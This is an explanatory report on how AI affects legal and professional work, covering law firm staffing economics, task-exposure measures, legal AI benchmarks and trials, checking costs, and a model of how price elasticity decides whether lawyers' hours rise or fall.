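# AI and jobs in law and other professions: displacement, regulation, training and meaningful work

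## What do professionals do, and what counts as displacement?

A profession, such as law, medicine or accounting, is an occupation with its own training, standards and discipline, and often a legal right to do certain work. Clients pay lawyers and accountants largely to read, research, write and advise, and AI systems that produce text now do a good part of that work. The effect on people in these occupations depends on what these systems can do, how firms divide and price their work, who may lawfully do it, and whether clients buy more of it when it costs less.

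### What marks a profession

Scholars have long disagreed about how to define the professions. *The Future of the Professions* (Susskind and Susskind, 2018) divides theorists into "functionalists", who explain professions by the roles they perform for society, and "traitists", who look for features that all professions share. According to 2Civility's *Future Law*, the Susskinds themselves list four features: specialised knowledge, admission by credentials, regulated activities and a common set of values.

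According to *Lawyers*, by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, an American lawyer usually studies full time for seven years after high school, passes a state bar exam, and satisfies an admitting board about their character and past conduct. Each state's highest court sets the admission rules, and many lawyers must keep taking courses to stay licensed.

Who may legally do certain work varies by country. In England and Wales, as the Legal Services Board's *Reserved legal activities* explains, the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities to authorised people: speaking for others in court, conducting litigation, preparing certain property and court documents, preparing probate papers, notarial work and administering oaths. Unless exempt, anyone else who does this work commits a crime. Ordinary legal advice is not reserved, so an unlicensed person or a software company may give it.

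Muzio, Aulakh and Kirkpatrick, in *Professional Occupations and Organizations*, define professionalism as a way of organising work in which members of the occupation, rather than their customers or employers, decide what the work is, how to do it and whether someone has done it well. Some sociologists think this control serves the public, because clients cannot judge expert work for themselves. Others think professions use it to protect their income and status. Andrew Abbott described professions as competing for control over kinds of problem, and a review of his 1988 book, *The system of professions*, notes that new technology can weaken one profession's control and create an opening for another. Many professionals also value their work for its own sake, which is another reason to want to protect it.

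### How a law firm makes its money

A law firm's equity partners own the firm and share its profits. Below them are non-equity partners (also called income partners), who have the title without a full share of the profits, and then associates, the salaried lawyers who are not partners. Paralegals support the lawyers by organising files, researching and drafting, usually without a law degree. Business services staff run finance, marketing, recruitment and technology. Georgetown Law's *Working in a Law Firm* slides (2017) summarise the economics as hours times rate equals revenue. Large firms usually price their work by the billable hour, which is an hour of work charged to a client.

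A simple case shows how a partner profits from a junior's hours. Mondaq's *What If DOGE Paid a Visit to Your Law Firm* imagines a firm with 50 partners and 120 associates, each billing 1,500 hours a year. Associates cost clients $500 an hour. The firm pays its associates $30 million in total and spends another $50 million on rent, staff and technology. Dividing that overhead equally among the 170 lawyers gives these figures for one associate:

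| Item | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Fees (1,500 hours at $500) | $750,000 |
| Salary | −$250,000 |
| Share of overhead | −$294,000 |
| Left for the partners | $206,000 |

There are 2.4 associates for each partner, so each partner earns about $494,000 a year from associates' work. The partner's own hours, at $900 each, bring in roughly $1.06 million after overhead. This arrangement, in which a few partners profit from the billed work of many juniors, is called the staffing pyramid. If each associate billed 1,200 hours instead of 1,500, with rates and costs unchanged, the profit on each associate would drop from $206,000 to $56,000. A tool that does an associate's work faster can therefore hurt a firm that charges by the hour, unless the firm finds other work for the associate, raises its rates or cuts its costs. In *When Top Lawyers Earn $30 Million, Who Pays?*, Bryant criticises the billable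 hour for rewarding effort over efficiency but concedes that it remains the standard.

Prices at the top of the American market are far higher than in the example. The firm Davis Polk charged $1,410 an hour for second-year associates and $2,935 for the lead partner in an airline's bankruptcy, according to a court filing described in Above the Law's *Two Years Out of Law School and Billing $1,410/Hr* (2026). Associates at another New York firm, Milbank, earn between $235,000 and $455,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Milbank, McDermott Raise Associate Salaries Up to $455,000* (2026). At Davis Polk's associate rate, about 167 billed hours would cover the lowest of those salaries. Firms required far more than that in 2015–16, an average of 1,892 billable hours a year, according to *Update on Associate Hours Worked* by NALP, the American association that tracks legal hiring.

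Roe (2024), in *Am Law 100 Insights*, describes hiring more associates and keeping them busy as the old way to raise profits, but the hundred largest American firms have also been adding non-equity partners. Miranda (2026), in *Q2 2026 LFFI analysis*, reports figures for the Thomson Reuters Institute, which collects law firms' financial data. In the second quarter of 2026, associates worked 1.47 hours for every hour an equity partner worked, and non-equity partners worked 0.91. The associate figure had reached a record 1.55 at the end of 2025, when firms were hiring. The ratio measures how a firm splits its work between ranks and can rise while each associate's hours fall, so it doesn't show whether juniors have lost work.

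### One matter from start to finish

Lawyers call a piece of work for a client a matter. One example is helping an engineering company buy a smaller rival. A course from MCLE, a Massachusetts organisation that trains practising lawyers, divides such a sale into five phases: preparation, due diligence, negotiation and drafting, closing, and adjustments after closing.

In an acquisition, the two companies usually begin with a confidentiality agreement and a letter of intent, which sets out the main terms. The buyer's lawyers then carry out due diligence, in which they request and read the target company's contracts, leases, and records of employment and disputes, and report any problems. Meanwhile, according to the American law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2020), lawyers on both sides negotiate a purchase agreement containing statements about the target company's condition. In Britain, many of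 these statements are warranties, which are promises by the seller.

*M&A trainee solicitor tasks overview*, Hunt's account as a trainee at the British firm Pinsent Masons, gives an example of how the parts of the work connect. A seller might promise that nobody is threatening to sue the company. If someone has sent a letter claiming damages for breach of contract, the seller's lawyers must reveal it in a disclosure letter, or the buyer may have a claim later. The buyer's lawyers check the disclosure letter against what they have found. One document among thousands can change the price of the company or the promises in the contract, so the junior who reads it and the partner who negotiates over it depend on each other.

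For the buyer's law firm, the work typically divides like this:

| Task | Who usually does it |
|---|---|
| Take the client's instructions, advise on structure and price | Partner, with a senior associate |
| Negotiate the letter of intent | Partner or senior associate |
| Request documents and organise them | Junior associate, trainee or paralegal |
| Read the documents and flag problems | Junior associates; specialists in tax, employment and property |
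| Write the due diligence report | Junior associate drafts, senior associate corrects |
| Draft and negotiate the purchase agreement | Senior associate and partner |
| Check the seller's disclosure letter | Associate |
| Draft board minutes, share certificates and official forms | Trainee or junior associate |
| Collect signatures and run the closing | Associate and trainee |
| File forms and compile the final set of documents | Trainee or paralegal |
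| Send the bill and chase payment | Business services staff |

Coordination takes up a lot of lawyers' time. Howard Kennedy, a London firm, describes a senior associate's job as taking client instructions, working with trainees and paralegals, gathering advice from other departments and negotiating the main documents. Hunt remembers disclosure on the seller's side as long and painstaking, because the answers had to come from busy people in other departments. Software that reads contracts shortens part of this work, but someone still has to get answers from departments such as human resources.

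### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is a single piece of work, such as reading a lease to see whether the landlord can end it when the tenant company changes hands. A job is the set of tasks that one person does for one employer, and an occupation is a group of broadly similar jobs. The *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* entry in O*NET OnLine, a US government database of occupations, lists fourteen tasks, including preparing affidavits, meeting clients, filing papers with court clerks and managing lawyers' calendars. A machine could take over several of these tasks without eliminating any paralegal's job. The occupation could also shrink while paralegals still did every task, if fewer of them could do all the work.

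Estimates of how many jobs are at risk depend heavily on whether researchers assess whole occupations or the tasks within them. Frey and Osborne scored 702 American occupations as wholes, and those they placed at high risk from computers held about 47% of American workers. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked at tasks and found far fewer jobs at high risk. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) cites task-level estimates of 9% to 14% for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

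Task exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) counts a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes, at equal quality. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose AI system could do this alone, ½ if it would also need special software, deeper links to an employer's systems or the ability to interpret images, and 0 if AI could not do it. The paper then weights each task's score by the task's share of working time. An imaginary paralegal who spends half the week drafting (score 1), 30% searching the firm's own records (½) and 20% in meetings and at court (0) would have an exposure score of 0.5 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.65.

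Legal occupations average 0.60 on this measure and paralegals score 0.86, compared with 0.49 and 0.53 in a widely used index from 2023. The scores come from the judgements of seven AI models, adjusted to fit records of how people use the chatbot Claude, and not from timing paralegals at work. The value of ½ is a convention. Changing it from 0 to 1 raises the number of American workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 from 8.6 million to 45 million.

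High exposure does not show that anyone has lost work. Mouchel and colleagues warn against reading it as displacement, a measure of actual use, or a forecast of wages. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that the risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations began to rise before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so some of what looks like an effect of AI must have begun with something else.

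Automation is AI doing a task in place of a person, and augmentation is AI helping a person who still does it. Most tasks can be either. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports counts of requests to Claude in which the two uses are at similar levels for most tasks, and only a small share of tasks lean strongly one way. In the company purchase, an associate might let a tool summarise 300 leases and send the summary on, or read the leases and use the tool to look for missed clauses.

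Whether a tool counts as automation or augmentation also depends on whether we look at the task or the whole job. A tool that reads leases automates that task but augments the associate whose job includes much else. Augmentation can also eliminate jobs. If every associate gets through twice as much work and clients want no more than before, the firm needs half as many associates.

### The forms displacement takes

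Displacement is a fall in the work available to people in an occupation because a machine does it. An automated task is where it starts, but on its own it may change very little, since the person may simply move on to other work. Return to the imaginary firm, whose 120 associates bill 180,000 hours a year, and suppose that AI removes a tenth of those hours and nothing replaces them. The missing 18,000 hours equal the work of twelve associates, and the firm can absorb the loss in several ways:

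- It keeps everyone, and each associate bills 1,350 hours instead of 1,500.
- It lets people leave as they normally would and hires twelve fewer replacements.
- It holds down salaries or bonuses.
- It lays off twelve people.

A firm that loses a given amount of work may cut hours, lay someone off or leave a vacancy unopened, and some of these responses are easier to detect than others. Shorter hours appear in the firm's billing records, which outsiders rarely see. A layoff may be reported in the news. A vacancy that never opened leaves almost no evidence, and the person it affects, perhaps a law student two years from graduating, may never know that the job would have existed.

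An occupation with steady turnover can shrink for years without dismissals if firms don't replace the people who leave. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 31,500 openings a year for American lawyers between 2024 and 2034, but only 35,900 additional jobs over the whole decade. Roughly nine in ten openings would therefore replace someone who retires or leaves.

Whether lost work counts as displacement here depends partly on the cause. Firms send routine work to cheaper providers, and clients buy less legal help in a recession. Neither is displacement, though both can look like it in employment figures.

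### What people expect to happen

Forecasts fall into three broad positions. The Susskinds are the best-known advocates of the replacement view. Harvard Law School's *The Future of the Professions* (2016) summarizes their argument, which describes two futures, one in which today's professions become more efficient and another in which increasingly capable systems gradually replace professionals. They expect the second to prevail. A review on a London School of Economics (LSE) blog quotes them predicting "a decline in demand for the traditional professions", along with new roles such as process analysts and specialist "empathizers".

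Others expect reorganisation, in which the professions survive but firms divide the work differently, perhaps with a smaller proportion of juniors. In ECGI's *The New Math of Law Firm Profitability*, Gretta Rusanow, who advises law firms at the bank Citi, discusses how firms are rethinking their staffing structure as costs rise and they adopt generative AI. Muzio and colleagues also suggest that professions may change form without declining.

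The argument that AI could expand legal work starts from the legal needs people leave unmet because help costs too much or is hard to find. If AI makes help cheaper, more people may seek it, and lawyers may have more work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects demand for legal work to continue and the number of American lawyers to grow by 4% between 2024 and 2034, even as firms automate or outsource some routine work. It does not argue that cheaper help from AI will cause this growth.

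## Which legal tasks can AI do?

Forecasts about lawyers' jobs depend on assumptions about how well AI does legal work. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme. Benchmarks test AI systems on their own, though a few also give lawyers the same tasks for comparison. Randomised trials measure how much faster or better people work with an AI tool by giving it to some of them at random. Neither method covers a real matter from start to finish at a firm, where lawyers have to find out what the client wants and check the work before anyone relies on it.

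Older benchmarks consist of short questions, and AI systems now answer most of them correctly. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, the best model's score was 88.56% as of 1 October 2026, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026). Vals AI, an American company that tests AI systems, also ran several of the studies below. Newer tests require whole pieces of work, and AI systems score much lower on them.

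### Legal research

Legal research means finding the statutes and court decisions that govern a question, checking that they are still good law, and working out an answer. In Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a 2025 study, four AI products and lawyers from a US firm answered the same 200 questions about American law. The lawyers could use any database but no generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Half the marks were for accuracy, 40% for sources and 10% for whether the answer was ready to share with a colleague or client.

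The AI products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. AI did better on 150 of the questions, by an average of 31 points. Where the lawyers did better, they led by an average of 9 points. They outscored AI on four of the ten question types, mostly where the answer took context or judgement. Vals AI thinks the lawyers lost some marks because they wrote shorter answers that left out items on the marking scheme. Vendors could withdraw before publication. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), key companies did not take part and at least one major vendor took part but kept its results private, so the published scores may overstate how well legal AI products perform as a whole.

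Stricter marking makes AI look much less capable. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 413 questions written by practising American attorneys. Each model could search the web and a database of court decisions. An answer counted as correct only if it met every item on the marking scheme, about nine on average, and every source it cited checked out. The share of questions answered correctly by this standard is the all-pass rate. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85.4% of the available marks but had an all-pass rate of only 42.9%. The models all came out between February and June 2026, so newer ones may do better.

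Most of the failures were substantive. Across all the models, 29.5% of answers missed at least one of the most heavily weighted items, such as the central legal conclusion. The pass rate was 20.4% on questions that required reconciling several authorities and 29.9% on the rest. It was lowest in family law, at 14.9%, and highest in health law, at 44.2%. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 42.9% to 8.7% without search tools, so most of its ability came from looking up and reading the law. A model can also do well on short questions and poorly on legal research. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranks fourth on LegalBench but answered only 20.8% of these research questions fully correctly.

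AI is also weak at comparing the laws of many states. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, 2026) tested two commercial products against a survey of state laws that attorneys at the US Department of Labor had compiled by hand over several months. Westlaw AI was accurate 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Both did worse than a standard system that retrieved relevant text and passed it to a model, which had reached 70% on yes-or-no questions in earlier work. Some errors came from failing to find the right provision, and others from misreading exceptions.

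### Reviewing and summarising documents

The best comparison of AI with lawyers on document work is Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report*, from February 2025. Law firms supplied questions and documents, some of them hundreds of pages long. A staffing company sent the same questions to independent lawyers, who thought they were doing ordinary client work. An AI model marked all the answers. The table shows the percentage scores.

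| Task | Lawyers | Best AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a document | 70.1 | 94.8 |
| Summarising documents | 50.3 | 77.2 |
| Analysing transcripts | 53.7 | 77.8 |
| Extracting specific information | 71.1 | 75.1 |
| Building a chronology | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Redlining (marking changes to a contract) | 79.7 | 65.0 |
| Researching company filings | 70.1 | 55.2 |

AI's advantage is clearest in summaries, where all four AI tools scored higher than the lawyers. The marking scheme gave credit for each expected point, so a short summary lost marks for omissions even if a busy partner would have preferred it. The lawyers' score of 50.3% therefore doesn't mean that half of what they wrote was wrong.

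The lead on extraction was small and within the margin of error. Tools did well when they had to find one clause in a short document, but often stopped too early when several clauses were relevant. This can be a problem in the purchase of a company, where a missed clause may affect the price. When asked to find all the text disclaiming warranties in one set of documents, every tool found at least one of the three relevant clauses, but none found all three.

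Those tools are now old, and developers have since built systems for much larger reviews. *Post-Training RLM Agents for M&A Diligence*, from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, describes one. A single task can involve up to 80 million tokens of text (a token is usually a little shorter than a word), far more than a model can take in at once, so Harvey's software has one AI agent split the reading among others. With this approach, the share of marking criteria met rose by an average of 39.1 percentage points across seven models. This is a vendor's own result, but it suggests that a poor score on document review may be due as much to the software around a model as to the model itself.

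### Drafting

Two randomised trials measured how AI changes the speed and quality of legal writing. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz ran the first in the summer of 2023 and reported it in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Sixty law students at the University of Minnesota each did four tasks typical of junior lawyers, with or without GPT-4, after several hours of training in how to use it. The researchers timed the students and graded the work blind.

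| Task | Change in grade (4-point scale) | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit) | +0.17 | −24.1% |
| Drafting a contract | +0.24 | −32.1% |
| Drafting a section of an employee handbook | +0.07 | −21.1% |
| Writing a memo to a client | −0.07 | −11.8% |

With GPT-4, the students worked much faster, but the quality of their work hardly changed. Where quality did improve, weaker students gained the most. Fast and slow students saved roughly the same amount of time.

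Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two newer AI tools with 127 students at Minnesota and Michigan. Vincent AI retrieved legal sources and based its answers on them, while OpenAI's o1-preview was a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. Each student did two tasks with Vincent AI, two with o1-preview and two without AI. The tasks included client emails, contracts, legal memos and the analysis of a complaint (Needham 2025, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*).

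This time the quality of the work improved too. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025), based on the working paper, reports gains of about 10% to 28% on four tasks for o1-preview and 8% to 15% for Vincent AI. Both tools also cut the time spent on five of the six tasks by between 12% and 37%. Quality improved mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, though o1-preview also improved the legal analysis in three tasks. The evidence on accuracy was mixed. Neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement, the only contract in the trial. Work by students using o1-preview contained 11 invented facts or sources. Work by those using Vincent AI contained 3, about the same as work by students without AI.

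Two law firms and the two law schools funded the trials, and the makers of the two tools provided free access but no money. The main limitation is that the participants were students, who don't know what an experienced lawyer knows about a client or a field, so a partner might gain less from the same tool or spot its mistakes sooner. Both trials also used models that are now several generations old.

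LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) describes a separate study in which AI tools matched or beat lawyers on the same contract drafting assignments. The lawyers took nearly 13 minutes per task and the tools took seconds, not counting the time a lawyer would need to read the result.

### Negotiating contracts

Part of contract negotiation is done in writing, with each side redlining the other's draft and sending it back. In the early 2025 comparison, lawyers beat the best AI tool at redlining by almost 15 points. A good redline depends on knowing which terms the client would give up, and this information may not be in the contract.

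Harvey's own benchmark, which uses the all-pass rule, includes contract tasks for companies' in-house lawyers. In 2026 Harvey trained a model called Tenet for legal work. Tenet's all-pass rate on the contract tasks was 2 percentage points higher than that of the model it was built from, a 20% relative improvement. These figures imply a rise from about 10% to about 12%, so even the specialised model failed at least one criterion in almost nine tasks out of ten. None of these tests includes an opponent who refuses a term, makes a threat or offers a trade.

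### Complete matters

*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of practice, with more than 75,000 marking criteria. Lawyers created the tasks by breaking real matters into the pieces of work that a partner would give an associate. For each task, an AI agent receives a folder of files and an instruction that averages about fifty words. It must decide which files are relevant and produce a finished document, such as a memo.

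In one task, a fictional company is about to be sold for $458 million. The agent must find contracts that let a customer or supplier object when the company's owner changes, then write a memo that assesses the risk and recommends what to do. The agent's folder holds eight important contracts among other files. The marking scheme has 57 criteria covering nine legal problems. The criteria include whether the memo totals the money at risk and notices that agreements define a change of control differently. The task counts as complete only if the memo passes all 57.

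Vals AI runs the benchmark on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private so that developers can't train their models on them. Two AI models mark each submission, and the score is the average of their pass rates. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon first on 19 November 2026 with 27.1%, although it met 96.3% of the individual criteria. It took about 29 minutes and cost $10.55 per task. Meta's Muse Ember scored 25.0% at 12 cents per task. With only 120 tasks, each score has a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so the order of the top few models means little.

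According to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), the best score on the test rose from about 7% in May to 25% in October. Better models may not explain the whole rise, because Harvey and Vals AI have also corrected the test and the software around it. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported a best score of 14.2% on a separate version with different software and a different judge. Thirteen of the 28 models in that version passed no tasks.

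### What does an all-pass rate of 27% mean?

A model can meet 96% of the criteria and still fail most tasks because each task has about 62 criteria on average (75,000 criteria across 1,200 tasks). If Gemini 4 Argon had a 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion, and its errors were independent, it would meet all 62 about 10% of the time (0.963 to the power of 62). Its actual rate is nearly three times as high, which suggests that its errors cluster, with several in some tasks and none in others.

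The calculation depends on the number of criteria per task, which may differ between the 120 private tasks and the public ones. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* gives newer totals of 1,749 tasks and more than 100,000 criteria, or about 57 per task, at which independent errors would produce a pass rate of 12%. If the private tasks averaged only 35 criteria, that rate would be about 27%, leaving no clustering to explain. Tasks also differ in length, and a few short ones can raise the average pass rate.

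Grupen and colleagues defend the all-pass rule by arguing that a report that finds eight of ten risks is incomplete, and that a missed risk might surface after the deal closes. That is a good reason not to send such a report to a client, but the rule is a harsh measure of how useful a draft is. The criteria include formatting choices, so a formatting error fails a task just as a missed lawsuit does. Partners routinely correct associates' drafts, and a draft that needs three corrections can still save a lot of work.

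Marking errors also affect the results. Before the November results, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no answer could have met, which had made any task containing one impossible to pass. If a judge wrongly failed one correct criterion in a hundred, it would reject 46% of perfect answers to tasks with 62 criteria. Judges can also pass work they should fail, and a marking scheme won't catch a mistake its writers did not anticipate. Human marking would not remove the problem. When Drozdov and colleagues asked three attorneys to mark the same answers, the attorneys agreed with the majority on an average of 83.4% of items.

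The 27% figure also doesn't show whether lawyers would do better. *Parthenon Law* (2026), which describes an AI system for these tasks, notes that the benchmark has no controlled run by human lawyers. The paper sets the human standard at 100% by definition, because that is the level work must reach before a firm releases it. Associates working alone from the same folder would probably fail some tasks too.

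OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with people across 44 occupations, including lawyers. Experienced professionals wrote assignments from their own work, and these took an average of seven hours to complete. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a human expert's, without labels showing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons across all the occupations. The set that experts graded has only five tasks per occupation, too few to say much about lawyers in particular.

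### What does checking cost?

A lawyer who uses AI still has to review what it produces, and the time this takes decides how much the tool saves. Suppose a task takes seven hours by hand, the GDPval average, and checking an AI draft takes one hour. If the lawyer throws away every draft that fails and starts again, the expected time is:

checking time + (share of drafts that fail × time to do the task by hand)

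With a pass rate of 27.1%, the expected time is 1 + (0.729 × 7), or 6.1 hours, a saving of less than an hour. At that pass rate, the tool would waste time if checking took more than 1.9 hours. If the lawyer can instead repair a failed draft in two hours, the expected time drops to about 2.5 hours. Whether lawyers can repair drafts matters far more here than the pass rate. Patwardhan and colleagues did a similar calculation for OpenAI's models and found that the models could save experts time and money, even when the expert sometimes had to do the whole task.

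An hour is a plausible figure for checking, since GDPval's graders took more than an hour on average for each comparison. Some checks are quick, such as looking up whether a cited case exists. Others take nearly as long as the original work. Someone may have to read all 300 leases to know that a report on them missed nothing. Most failed runs in *Legal Research Bench* left out part of the answer. Only 4.3% of runs met every criterion but failed because of a bad source, which is the easiest kind of mistake to look up.

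People also miss errors. The invented material in the 2025 trial appeared in work that students had chosen to hand in, and courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing made-up citations. Revising with AI can also make work worse. In a later trial at Minnesota, some students with strong first drafts ended up with weaker memos, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*.

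Computing costs little compared with a lawyer's time. *Parthenon Law* prices that time at $349 an hour, about 33 times what Gemini 4 Argon costs per task. Lawyers seem to recognize that the main difficulty is checking AI's work. In a survey of 72 lawyers who use AI for legal work, reported by LawSites, 35% said easier checking would do the most to increase their use of it, while 21% chose better accuracy. Only 6% said they needed perfect accuracy before using a tool.

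### How much of a lawyer's time do these tasks take?

In *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* (2017), Remus and Levy used law firms' invoices to corporate clients from 2012 to early 2015 to see how lawyers spent their billed hours. They then judged how far the software of the time could reduce the work in each category. The table shows each category's share of billed hours at firms with more than 1,000 lawyers.

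| Expected effect of automation | Share of hours | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4.1% | Document review |
| Moderate | 39.7% | Legal analysis and strategy (28.5%), document drafting (5.0%), case administration (3.7%), due diligence (2.0%), legal research (0.5%) |
| Light | 56.0% | Court appearances and preparation (13.9%), legal writing (11.4%), advising clients (9.3%), fact investigation (9.2%), other communications (8.8%), negotiation (3.0%), document management (0.4%) |

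Large firms would lose an estimated 13% of lawyers' hours if they adopted all the new technology at once, or about 2.5% a year over a more realistic five years, according to ABA Journal's *Experts say AI isn't replacing lawyers*. The estimate was based on the view that computers could automate only fairly structured and repetitive tasks, ABA Journal's *Will technology create a lawyer 'jobs-pocalypse'?* reports.

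That reasoning no longer holds. Remus and Levy expected AI to have only a light effect on legal writing, but the 2025 trial found some of its largest productivity gains in persuasive letters. They expected a moderate effect on legal analysis, the biggest category, and a reasoning model has since improved students' analysis in half the tasks tested. The 13% estimate is probably too low for what AI can now do, although neither trial measured how many hours a firm would lose.

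The breakdown of hours is still useful if read with care. Large firms had already sent much of their document review to cheaper contract lawyers by then, so automating all the review they kept would have removed only about 4% of their billed hours. The 0.5% for research is almost certainly too low, because clients dislike paying for it and, as one interviewee told Remus and Levy, billing lawyers might record it under another heading. The invoices also leave out lawyers who work alone, who made up about 40% of the American profession.

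### Advising clients, negotiating in person and appearing in court

Advising, negotiation, court work and other communications made up 35% of billed hours at the largest firms in Remus and Levy's data. The evidence on AI is thinnest for these tasks, partly because they are hard to mark. Drozdov and colleagues left out client counselling, negotiation and strategy because their test needed questions with objectively correct answers.

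Advice often begins with finding out what the problem is. A client who asks how to dismiss an employee may not mention that the employee has just complained about discrimination, and a good lawyer knows to ask. Benchmarks mostly skip this step. GDPval puts the full context in the instructions and leaves out tasks that depend on communication between people. Models did worse on it when they were given less context. In Harvey's benchmark the agent has to work out which files matter, but it has no client to question. The trials tested only written advice. In the 2023 trial, the client memo was the only task on which GPT-4 lowered the average grade, and the drop was slight.

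The redlining tests cover the written part of negotiation. None of the benchmarks described here includes a live negotiation, which also involves judging whether the other side means what it says and deciding when to concede.

In court work, AI can help write a complaint and analyse the other side's, and Gemini 4 Argon met 96.2% of the criteria on Harvey's litigation tasks. Those tasks don't include questioning a witness or answering a judge who interrupts. Remus and Levy's invoice data combine court preparation and appearances in one category, so it is unclear how much of that 13.9% was desk work that AI might now do.

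## When does automating tasks reduce the number of lawyers?

When AI takes over part of a lawyer's work, each matter takes fewer hours. If bills fall as a result, clients may bring more matters. Whether lawyers have more work or less depends on which effect is larger. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, illustrates both outcomes with a lawyer freed from routine document review. A cheaper and better service could attract more clients, or there could be less legal work and fewer lawyers doing it.

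### The simple case

Suppose AI saves a share s of the hours on each matter, after counting the time spent checking its work. A matter that took 100 hours now takes 100 × (1−s) hours. If the hourly rate stays the same, the fee falls in the same proportion.

How many more matters clients then bring depends on the elasticity of demand, written ε. It is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If ε is the same at every price, the number of matters changes by a factor of (1−s)^(−ε). Total hours are the number of matters times the hours on each:

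hours after ÷ hours before = (1−s)^(−ε) × (1−s) = (1−s)^(1−ε)

When ε is 1, the extra matters exactly replace the lost hours. Below 1, total hours fall, and above 1 they rise.

Firms may also keep part of the saving, for instance by raising their hourly rates or charging a fixed fee. If clients receive half of it, a 30% saving in hours cuts the fee by 15%, and total hours are multiplied by 0.7 × 0.85^(−ε). The table shows both cases for s = 0.3.

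| Elasticity (ε) | Change in hours if the fee falls 30% | Change in hours if the fee falls 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −16% | −24% |
| 1 | 0% | −18% |
| 1.5 | +20% | −11% |
| 2 | +43% | −3% |

If firms pass on half the saving, lawyers' total hours fall unless ε is at least about 2.2. A 16% fall in hours means that about 100 associates can do the work that once took 120, if each bills as many hours as before.

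The formula treats lawyers' time as the only cost, but AI may not reduce a firm's overhead. If 40% of the fee covers overhead, a 30% saving in hours per matter lowers the fee by only 18%, and total hours fall by 6% even at ε = 1.5. The formula also assumes constant elasticity, but clients might respond strongly to the first price cut and hardly at all to the next.

A third assumption is that every extra matter needs as many human hours as the others. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI can fill whole positions, including new ones. At an elasticity of 1.5, where the simple formula predicts more work for people, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points. About 60% of the lost jobs come from reduced hiring, and the rest from layoffs. The rise in unemployment is only 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4 and is indistinguishable from zero at 8. The economy is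 simulated, but the results suggest that an elasticity just above 1 may not be enough to protect jobs.

### How strongly do clients respond to price?

Economists do not seem to have a usable estimate of ε for legal services. In *A Note on the Elasticity of Demand for Legal Services* (1975), Mabry called for one and gave a reason to think that lawyers underestimate ε. When one side in a dispute buys more legal help, the other side needs more too, so a price cut that persuades someone to sue also creates work for the defendant's lawyer. But clients who want advice on tax or contracts can often go to an accountant or a bank instead. Mabry left the size of each effect to later research.

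We can't get the missing number from history, because demand for lawyers also changes for reasons other than price. In *Legislation, Regulation and Litigation*, Reshef and Slattery (2024) found that legal services grew from 0.53% to 1.15% of American private-sector employment between 1970 and 1990, while relative pay in the industry almost doubled. Clients bought more even as lawyers became more expensive. They attribute the growth mainly to new laws on matters such as civil rights and the environment, and to deregulation that led to more litigation. A similar shift could hide the effect of AI. At s = 0.3 and ε = 0.5, a 20% rise in demand from some other cause would return lawyers' hours to their original level.

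Gary Wingens, who chairs the firm Lowenstein Sandler, argues that demand is elastic in Bloomberg Government's *AI Won't Replace Junior Lawyers. It Will Give Them Better Work* (2026). He appeals to the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed in the 1860s that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. One of his clients had shelved a large project because of its price. With AI, the firm cut the expected cost by about 70%, even though its hourly rates had risen. The project then went ahead, so in this case the cheaper service created work for the firm.

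It is only one case, and Wingens has an interest in the conclusion, since he runs a law firm and two of his sons practise law. He also expects clients to take some routine work in-house. One firm's experience may not hold for the whole profession, because a firm that cuts prices before its rivals do wins their clients, and its hours grow even if the profession's do not.

How much demand rises when legal work gets cheaper probably varies a lot between kinds of work. For a company spending $458 million on a rival, legal fees are a small part of the cost, and cheaper lease review won't lead it to make more acquisitions. Someone who dropped a claim because a lawyer cost more than the claim was worth may well hire one if fees fall. Unmet need of this kind, known as latent demand, is the strongest reason to expect a high elasticity in some areas of law.

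### New tasks and difficult leftovers

The simple case assumes that lawyers do the same tasks as before, only faster. In the framework of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, technology moves tasks from people to machines but also creates new tasks that people do better. Whether workers gain or lose depends partly on which process is faster. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, 18% of American workers in 2011–2023 had jobs that did not exist before 1970. Those jobs emerged over decades, though, while a firm can cut its hiring in a year.

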